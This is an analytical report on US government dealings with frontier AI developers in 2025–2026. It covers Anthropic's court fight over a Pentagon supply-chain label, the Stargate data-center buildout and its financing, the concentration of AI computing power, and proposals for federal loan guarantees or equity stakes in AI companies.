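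The district court in California heard the case under section 3252. It blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The judge found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticizing them in public, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had read the statute too broadly. Michael's emails undercut the idea that the department feared sabotage. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he wrote about the contract talks, "I think we are very close here." The court also found no authority for a ban on unrelated business with contractors. It did not require the department to buy from Anthropic and said the department could choose any AI vendor.

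The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews designations under the 2018 act, refused in April to suspend the exclusion and upheld it two to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch to disable Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. He also held that the act requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that "manipulate," listed beside "sabotage," means something deceptive or subversive, and that an openly stated contract term is neither.

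On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the label under the 2018 act stands, and Claude remains excluded from the department's supply chain.

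Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the dispute. One partner, with a contract worth millions a year, had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" and of customers who might delay or forgo purchases, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

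Anthropic kept growing despite all this. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and the third quarter brought in more than the previous two combined. Growth slowed in that quarter, but it probably would have anyway after such a rapid increase. The loss estimates came from a plaintiff with a reason to make them large. The revenue figures indicate that a leading developer can lose the Defense Department as a customer and keep growing. They don't show whether Anthropic would have survived a complete boycott, because the California court's order blocked the broadest measures within a month.

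### Paying for a second supplier

Michael told Vincent that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model." The department had signed agreements with four developers, but its classified work still depended on Claude.

The usual remedy is *dual sourcing*, in which a buyer pays for two suppliers so that it has an alternative if one fails. Let *p* be the chance that the main supplier fails, *L* the buyer's loss if it has no supplier, and *r* the chance that the second supplier is also unavailable when the first fails. The second supplier is worth having if it costs less than *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. With a 10 percent chance of failure, a loss of $2 billion and *r* of 30 percent, the buyer should be willing to pay up to $140 million for the second supplier. If developers build systems with similar flaws, *r* is high and a second supplier adds less protection.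 Dual sourcing protects well against contract disputes, which usually affect only one supplier.

NASA's Commercial Crew program, which pays companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, is a good precedent for buying frontier AI. NASA began in 2010 by dividing $50 million among five companies and gradually narrowed the field, a method called *down-selection*. SpaceX was not one of the first five but joined in 2011. In 2014, after its selection official judged Boeing's proposal the strongest, NASA awarded final contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX.

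SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's capsule first carried them in June 2024, but it had thruster failures and helium leaks on that flight. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and its two astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025. If NASA had funded only Boeing, its preferred supplier in 2014, it would have had no other American spacecraft to bring them home.

But the second supplier, Boeing, was expensive, and more than five years after SpaceX's first crewed flight it was still not a dependable alternative. NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep it in the program. Boeing still lost more than $2 billion on the capsule. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's guaranteed missions from six to four and decided that the first would carry only cargo.

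The comparison with AI is imperfect because NASA was by far the largest customer for both capsules, so its decision to fund two companies largely determined how many American companies could fly astronauts to the station. Other customers already pay for the development of frontier AI models, so the Defense Department can have a second supplier for little more than the cost of accreditation and integration. Dual sourcing is therefore much cheaper in AI, but it also has much less effect on the number of developers. If the department dropped OpenAI or Google, it would have one fewer supplier, but the company would almost certainly continue developing models.

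### Several winners, few openings for newcomers

The 2025 awards fit poorly with the claim that government purchasing concentrates the field. The government chose four rival developers on the same terms, and after expelling one, it still put three on GenAI.mil. Officials were worried enough about depending on one developer that the department promised in June to stop being "single-threaded to one AI provider."

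All four winners, however, were already among the best-funded developers in the country. The awards did not help a fifth company reach the frontier, and each winner gained experience and approvals that a fifth company would lack. American government purchasing seems to have had almost no effect so far on the number of frontier developers, while making it harder for other developers to enter government work. This barrier would matter more if government demand grew large enough to sustain a new developer.

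Having several suppliers also gives the government more leverage over the terms on which it uses AI. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A sole supplier with the same objections would have been much harder to dismiss. Henderson wrote in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

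## The Stargate venture and the concentration of computing power

Frontier developers spend far more on computing power than they earn from federal contracts. President Trump introduced Stargate on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. It was a plan to build data centers for OpenAI on a scale no company had attempted.

### From joint venture to brand name

Stargate, a new company, planned to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders would be OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund. SoftBank would handle the finances and OpenAI the operations. Trump offered emergency declarations to speed up construction and power supply, but no federal money.

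Construction at the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, started in the second quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Work on the most advanced part of Stargate therefore began before the announcement and can't be a result of it.

The joint venture itself did little. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that in mid-2025 it had not signed a single contract, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. The technology news site The Information later reported that the venture had hired no staff. Its unnamed sources also described a long dispute over control, which Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* summarizes. In this account, OpenAI wanted to own its data centers, but its investors balked at the upfront cost. OpenAI then argued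 with SoftBank over a site in Texas until the two reached a deal in a long meeting in Tokyo. SoftBank would own and develop the site, while OpenAI would control the design and sign a long lease.

The companies have confirmed the outcome but not the dispute. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds power plants and data centers, would build and operate a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, and lease it to OpenAI. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, so OpenAI owns part of the company that will lease it the campus.

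In 2025, OpenAI signed a cloud contract with Oracle, promising to buy $300 billion of computing power over five years. That September, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites and projected over $400 billion of investment within three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). Oracle has had to raise much of its share from investors. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle sold about $20 billion of stock and bonds in November 2026, with interest of between 7 and 8.65 percent on the bonds, and then declared the contract fully funded. "Stargate" now refers to a group of leases and cloud contracts, each with its own owner and lenders.

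### The American sites

The table gives Epoch AI's April 2026 estimates for the seven American sites, with newer figures for two of them. The gigawatt figures cover power for the whole facility, including cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Planned gigawatts | Planned H100-equivalents | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1.2 | 1.0 million | 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | 2.0 | 4.2 million | Late 2028 |
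| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | 2.2 | 5.1 million | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 1.2 | 2.5 million | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | 1.3 | 2.6 million | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | 1.4 | 2.9 million | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Under 0.3 | Under 0.3 million | Unknown |

In April only the Abilene site was running, at half its planned size. By November 1 it had the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The higher figure for Doña Ana County comes from Epoch AI's September update, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

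Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd largest AI data centers held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million, of which Abilene, though very large, has a little over 2 percent.

Stargate's seven sites together would hold the equivalent of 18 to 19 million H100 chips, nearly as much as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This comparison overstates Stargate's eventual share, because most of its capacity arrives in late 2028, when the world's stock will be much larger. That stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, an increase of about 13 million. Yearly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, the world will have roughly 345 million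 at the end of 2028, and the seven sites will account for about 5 percent. If additions only double each year, the sites' share will be about 9 percent.

Both figures assume that OpenAI's partners finish on time. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Michigan site. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that gigawatt projects were running late and that both companies were looking for 20- to 30-megawatt sites to fill the gap. OpenAI is still adding large projects, including a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*).

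### Stargate abroad

OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for projects in other countries. The largest is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Unlike the American sites, it depends on the US government to grant Nvidia export licenses for advanced chips.

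Stargate Norway followed in July 2025, with plans for 230 megawatts near Narvik. The British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were to build it, and OpenAI was to be a customer. Stargate UK, a September 2025 plan with Nscale and Nvidia, was much smaller. It was to start with 8,000 chips and might grow to 31,000. OpenAI also announced plans in South Korea, with Samsung and SK, and in Argentina.

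In spring 2026 OpenAI paused the British project, citing energy prices and regulation, and Microsoft reportedly took over capacity in Norway that Nscale had intended for OpenAI. Neither change made much difference to OpenAI's computing power, since the Norwegian site's planned 230 megawatts equal about 2.5 percent of the capacity planned at the seven American sites. The host countries had more at stake, because a government that wants sovereign AI gets chips on its own soil from such a project, but the American developer using them can leave.

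### What governments gave the Ohio campus

Government support is easiest to see in Pike County, Ohio, at a former federal plant that enriched uranium during the Cold War. SB Energy plans 10 gigawatts of data centers there and about as much new power generation. The Energy Department announced the project in March 2026, before any tenant had publicly committed to it. On August 17, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years at the site, now called PORTS-Pike (OpenAI, 2026).

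Those 8 gigawatts are "IT power," the electricity that reaches the computers. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio should open in 2028, largely on existing power infrastructure, and construction should continue until 2032.

| Input | Who provides it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the land | US Energy Department | Lease to a company affiliated with SB Energy |
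| Faster permitting | US Permitting Council and other agencies | Coordinated reviews on a public timetable |
| Gas power plants | Japan, under a trade agreement with the United States | $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts |
| Transmission lines | SB Energy, with the utility AEP Ohio | $4.2 billion, which SB Energy pays |
| Data centers | SB Energy | It builds, owns and operates them |
| Rent | OpenAI | Payments begin as each part opens |
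| Credit support | Nvidia | $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy and a guarantee of up to $105 billion |

The value of the land is hard to judge. The Department of Energy's fact sheet (2026) does not state the rent, and SB Energy has promised to pay for a faster cleanup of the site, which may benefit the government. The campus also extends onto private land. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the federal permitting record currently covers about 1,300 acres next to the government's property, all of it private, so the first buildings may not need the federal lease.

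The permitting help comes from FAST-41, a 2015 program under which federal agencies coordinate their environmental reviews and publish deadlines. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes the campus as the first project in the program's high-performance computing category. FAST-41 doesn't waive any environmental law or bind the states. In July, Ohio's environmental agency found an application for a water-quality certificate incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species. Federal agencies aim to finish key parts of their review in late December 2026.

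Japan's $33.3 billion is the largest public input. It is part of the $550 billion that Japan committed to invest under its trade agreement with the Trump administration. The US president chooses the projects, and Japan's state-owned lender and export insurer provide or guarantee much of the financing. The US government has in effect directed Japanese public money to a power supply for a company that leases facilities to OpenAI.

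The size of the subsidy depends on how much the terms differ from those of private lenders. If the interest rate on the whole sum were one percentage point lower, the project would save $333 million a year. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, so even if SB Energy passed on the entire saving, it would be less than 1 percent of that spending. The financing would matter more if no private lender would have funded the plants. So far the developers are seeking approval for only about 2 of the 9.2 gigawatts.

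In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), AEP's chairman, Bill Fehrman, called such an investment impossible without the partnership between the administration, SoftBank and his company. Fehrman had an obvious reason to praise a partner at its own announcement. But electricity supply is a real bottleneck, and a government that can provide land, permits and generation together may save a developer years.

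The government formally favored SB Energy, which could have taken any developer as a tenant, but OpenAI was the most likely one because SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and OpenAI owns part of SB Energy. Similar support is also available to other companies. The Energy Department chose four other federal sites for private AI data centers in July 2025, and an executive order that month directed agencies to use FAST-41 for large data centers generally.

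Local governments offer more conventional help. In September 2025, Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the New Mexico site. Under the bonds, the county lends no money but becomes the formal owner of the property, which exempts the site from property tax. The developers instead pay the county about $360 million over 30 years. That tax break could easily be worth more to the project than cheap federal land.

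### Nvidia's guarantee

SB Energy has to borrow huge sums years before it collects any rent, and its main tenant has not yet made a profit. Nvidia reduces the lenders' risk with a residual-value guarantee, which covers the land, power and buildings, but not the chips, for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

The guarantee takes effect if OpenAI stops paying rent or defaults on the lease because it is insolvent. The owners then look for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what they recover. If the guaranteed value of one part of the campus were $40 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $25 billion, Nvidia would owe $15 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payment, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

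Nvidia disclosed the $105 billion cap in a securities filing. OpenAI's announcement mentions credit support without giving an amount. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, cites unnamed Wall Street Journal sources who said that Nvidia could extend its support to the whole campus. This is consistent with Data Center Frontier's report that Nvidia has an option to cover about another 3.75 gigawatts.

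The guarantee is entirely private, although it serves the purpose that OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 a federal backstop might serve. It may also favor OpenAI more than anything the government gave it. Nvidia gains a site that will use only its hardware, and the Journal expects the campus to hold hundreds of billions of dollars of its chips. A small developer cannot offer a comparable order in return for credit.

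Nvidia would be most likely to pay during a general slump in AI, when OpenAI would be most likely to default and other tenants would be hardest to find. Nvidia's chip sales would presumably be falling at the same time.

### Who has the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to a separate Epoch AI calculation, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Subtracting Google's and Meta's holdings from the five-company total leaves about 7 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

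| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25 percent |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 7 million | 35 percent |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11 percent |
| Chinese companies together | 1 million | 5 percent |
| SpaceX's AI division (its two main sites) | 0.55 million | 3 percent |
| All others | 4 million | 21 percent |

These figures count chips sold, and perhaps a fifth of them were not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also describes "owner" as an informal label, because outside investors hold part of some data centers.

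China's share of AI computing power is larger by location than by ownership. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. The gap is wide by either measure, and only three of the 60 largest sites are in China.

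Computing power is more evenly divided among the developers that use it. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. DeepMind's actual total could be a million higher, so OpenAI may not have had the most. Treating these five as the whole market gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 2,200, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms.

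### Whether Stargate concentrates it

OpenAI has so far not been pulling away from its rivals in computing power, as it should be if Stargate were concentrating frontier computing in the company. Its power capacity tripled in 2024, before Stargate was announced, and tripled again in 2025. Stargate may have helped with the second tripling, which started from a larger base and was harder to achieve, but capacity grew no faster than it had the year before.

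Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in computing capacity without a White House announcement. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. It also agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, the world's largest, for up to $15 billion a year.

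The development next to the Abilene campus is also hard to reconcile with a state-backed monopoly. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Once it declined to pay for the land, the power and the builder, it had no control over them, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 megawatts with Crusoe, the company that builds the campus.

But the capacity went to Microsoft, not to a newcomer. The same happened in Norway, and SpaceX's spare chips went to Anthropic. When one of the largest companies gives up computing power, usually only another of them can afford it. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI also considers the two companies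 the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 percent in the rental price of AI chips in early 2026. Smaller developers pay that higher price whether or not a government was involved.

Stargate contributes to this squeeze, but it also makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, once its main supplier. Oracle and SoftBank own the chips at the seven sites, and SoftBank was not previously among the large owners. The program therefore spreads chip ownership a little more widely while adding to the computing power that OpenAI uses.

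The Ohio campus could change the balance after 2028, since its 8 gigawatts are more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Government help there would matter most if OpenAI could not find the power elsewhere. But OpenAI's partners in Shackelford and Doña Ana counties are already building private gas plants on site to avoid the queue for grid connections, without federal land or Japanese money. Public support in Ohio probably affects where and how soon OpenAI gets its next 8 gigawatts more than whether it gets them.

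## State shareholdings, guarantees and bailouts

A government could promise to cover the losses if an AI developer stops paying, as Nvidia did for OpenAI in Ohio. It could also own part of the developer. Both ideas came up in Washington between November 2025 and July 2026, each time with OpenAI at the center, and neither has become policy.

### How a guarantee lowers the interest rate

Lenders charge risky borrowers extra interest to make up for the loans that go bad. When a state guarantees a loan, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower defaults, so the lender has no reason to charge extra.

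For a one-year loan, let *i* be the interest rate on a perfectly safe loan, *p* the chance of default, and *L* the share of the loan that the lender loses in a default. A lender that charges *r* breaks even if

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + *p*(1 − *L*) = 1 + *i*

so it needs a rate of *r* = (*i* + *pL*)/(1 − *p*). The table assumes a $100 billion loan, a safe rate of 5 percent and a loss of 60 percent in a default. A full guarantee brings every borrower's rate down to 5 percent.

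| Chance of default | Rate without a guarantee | Yearly saving with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5.7 percent | $0.7 billion |
| 3 percent | 7.0 percent | $2.0 billion |
| 5 percent | 8.4 percent | $3.4 billion |
| 10 percent | 12.2 percent | $7.2 billion |

For a borrower with a 3 percent chance of default, the guarantee cuts the interest rate by two percentage points and saves $2 billion a year, about 4 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing power in 2026. The riskiest borrower in the table saves about 11 times as much as the safest. A guarantee would therefore do much more for a developer that lenders consider risky than for Google, which would gain little because it can already borrow cheaply.

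The guarantee shifts the risk to the state without reducing it. With a 3 percent annual chance of default, the state usually pays nothing, but in a default it owes $65 billion: $60 billion in lost principal and $5 billion in interest. Its average cost is $1.95 billion a year, almost exactly what the borrower saves. If the state charged a fee of that size, it would be giving no subsidy, though it might still make possible a loan that no bank would offer alone.

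Most of the saving would reach developers as lower rent. If only one developer gets the lower rent, a competitor may leave the market, as in the entry model. If the favored developer could not have borrowed without the guarantee, the guarantee might instead keep that developer in the market.

### The backstop remark

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, raised the idea of a federal guarantee at a Wall Street Journal event on November 5, 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Friar said that OpenAI wanted to buy the latest chips before its competitors to keep its technological lead, and that the money might come from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources. When the interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar said "Exactly," according to the exchange published by The Blaze.

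That night Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point." The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and "if one fails, others will take its place." In the same post, quoted in *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI*, he said the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier to get.

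OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also opposed bailouts and governments picking winners. But PC Gamer noted that he had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. A chip factory can supply any developer, so such a guarantee is much less selective than one for OpenAI's own data centers. OpenAI would still gain more than most because it is one of the largest users of chips.

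Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the retraction. In a text the Senate Banking Committee published, she suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have to rescue it. The AI Now Institute objected that public support had already begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits for data centers and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers.

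Sacks's promise of no bailout is believable because there are five developers, so the government can let one fail and buy from the other four. If there were only one, its bankruptcy would leave the government without a domestic supplier, and lenders would know that. A policy that reduces the number of developers therefore makes a later bailout more likely, whatever officials say beforehand.

### From Intel to a 5 percent stake in OpenAI

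The precedent for federal ownership is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, in a deal that grew out of CHIPS Act grants, according to Forkast. The purchase made the government Intel's largest shareholder. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), so the stake was worth more than $40 billion. Other chip stocks had also risen, and one successful purchase doesn't show that officials are good at choosing companies.

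Intel was one of about 20 companies in which the administration held an ownership stake of some kind, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The administration's "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto plant closures and some other business decisions.

Altman had discussed a government stake with White House officials for over a year before the talks became public in June 2026, according to CNBC reporting summarized in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate the shares. In April the company had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.

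On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far more demanding plan, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, and give the public votes and board seats. Altman met Sanders that week and rejected the 50 percent rate but backed the general idea, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 5, President Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and that the companies' executives would come to the White House. Some of those companies had not heard of Trump's plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

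The meeting had still not taken place by June 17, when *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) described a disagreement in the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new federal savings program for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had proposed a 5 percent stake. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, each leading American developer would put that share of its equity into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion and Anthropic's at $48.25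 billion. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware.

No AI developer had publicly agreed to give the government a stake by early December 2026. The CHIPS Act provided the money and legal authority for the Intel deal, but Axios expected a deal with AI developers to require a new act of Congress. Intel also received that money in exchange for its shares, whereas the AI companies would give theirs away. Giving up 5 percent of its stock would be especially expensive for Google, because the stake would include its search and advertising businesses.

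Gifts to children's accounts spread some of the wealth from AI without making the government a shareholder. SpaceX, which owns a frontier developer, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, will give two shares to every active Trump Account (Revell, *Trump Accounts explained*, 2026). Bessent said in November that an Anthropic founder would also make a large gift to the program (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026).

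### Whether lenders would expect a rescue

A stake donated to the state brings the developer no money, so it can't lower costs the way a grant does. If it protects the developer, it does so by changing how lenders or regulators behave.

In socialist economies, some state-owned firms lost money for years and stayed open because the state covered their losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described these firms in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) as having a *soft budget constraint*. A firm with a hard constraint has to close when it can no longer pay its bills. The constraint softens once managers and lenders expect a rescue, even if nobody has promised one. Managers then take bigger risks, and lenders have less reason to stop them.

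If lenders believe that the state would rescue a developer with probability *q*, they treat its chance of default, *p*, as *p*(1 − *q*) when they set its interest rate. A developer with a 10 percent chance of default and a 50 percent chance of rescue would pay 8.4 percent instead of 12.2 percent. On $100 billion of debt, it would save $3.8 billion a year, even without a law or formal promise of support.

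It is less clear that a 5 percent stake would create this expectation of a rescue. The government could lose at most $42.6 billion on its OpenAI shares at the July valuation, which would not justify spending $100 billion to save the company. But political pressure could matter more than the size of the loss. If the shares funded household dividends or were held in children's savings accounts, millions of voters would notice if they became worthless.

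A state may also rescue a company in which it owns no shares. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, compares OpenAI with a champion that Britain kept alive through subsidies and protective laws because the company's collapse would have deprived the empire of trade and administrative capacity as well as money. On this view, lenders expect a rescue because the state depends on the firm, and a shareholding adds little to that expectation.

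Others think the worry is misplaced. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that nothing in the technology industry is too big to fail. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, told an interviewer that AI companies are "not banks," TechStory reported. OpenAI has no depositors who could start a run, and its data centers would still work under a new owner. But Oracle and SB Energy both rely on their contracts with OpenAI to borrow, so an OpenAI default would spread to them.

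Lenders don't seem to be counting on a federal bailout so far. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio would have been worth much less to SB Energy's lenders if they had expected the government to rescue OpenAI, and Oracle had to pay at least 7 percent on its November bonds.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that a stake in every leading firm favors none of them, but the stakes would still help some firms borrow more cheaply than others. Equal stakes might make lenders equally confident that the state would rescue each firm, but the table shows that this confidence reduces borrowing costs far more for a risky borrower than for a safe one. OpenAI would gain much more than Google. This might even preserve the number of developers by saving the weakest one.

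Companies outside the group would be at a disadvantage. Deutscher noted that it was unclear whether the government would want shares in newer, well-funded laboratories such as Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs. If it didn't, they would keep all their equity but would have to compete for capital against companies that seemed to have government backing. David Sherman of the cloud network io.net told Axios that a stake would give one AI company a "government stamp of approval." A fund that included every leading firm would give that approval to five or six companies, but not to the next entrant.

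### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer would lose money when it restricted that developer. Axios raised this concern about OpenAI while the administration was deciding which developers could release which models. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models days earlier because of an order to keep them from foreign nationals. If such a delay cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, or $17 billion, a 5 percent shareholder would lose about $850 million.

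If the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would also profit from holding back Anthropic. A government with 5 percent of both would gain on one holding roughly what it lost on the other whenever customers switched between them. The neutrality argument is therefore fairly convincing when it comes to favoritism among the companies in the fund.

A shareholder with an equal stake in every firm can still be biased toward the group as a whole. In the entry model's example, four firms earn a combined 16 before fixed costs, while three earn 18.75. Someone who owns 5 percent of every firm is therefore better off if one leaves and no other enters. Economists who study investors with shares in competing companies call this the common-ownership problem. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund would protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

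The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, a larger claim than a 5 percent shareholding would give it, and it still regulates companies. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, including businesses that would pay more for AI if competition weakened, and a developer that makes losses owes little tax. A share price also falls visibly on the day of an unwelcome decision. A 5 percent stake probably adds only a modest financial conflict of interest, and the political embarrassment of a falling public fund may matter more.

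Ownership could also lead the government to regulate AI developers more strictly. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested that a stake might allow the White House to regulate their research and product releases more actively. A golden share like the one in US Steel would give the government direct control through a veto, whatever the size of its holding.

The public would get a small return per person on its shares. Sanders's office valued its proposed fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American a yearly dividend of $1,000. Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* reported that SpaceX was worth $2.2 trillion after its stock listing. At that valuation, 5 percent stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would together add about $200 billion to a fund. This would pay about $29 per person a year at the same payout rate as Sanders's fund. Shares in Google and Meta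 would increase that amount.

A small shareholding gives a government little extra information, because an ordinary shareholder in a listed company mostly sees what the company tells everyone. Board seats, as in Sanders's bill, would reveal more about strategy and finances. But a regulator worried about dangerous models needs access to them before release, which it can get without owning shares.

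### Influence without ownership

Some writers on AI policy call a state's influence over developers it doesn't own *soft nationalization*. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that the administration had completed a framework for these submissions by August. The delay of GPT-5.6 shows that a request may be enough to influence a company that has many other matters before the government.

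Championing a firm means helping it against its domestic rivals, while soft nationalization means steering what it does. A government can do either without the other. For example, it can give a developer a cheap site without trying to influence its models. The Trump administration tried to steer Anthropic without helping it, both in the contract dispute and in the order restricting access to the company's models. States can also combine help with ownership, as France does through the public investment bank Bpifrance's stake in Mistral, and as China does through its state funds.

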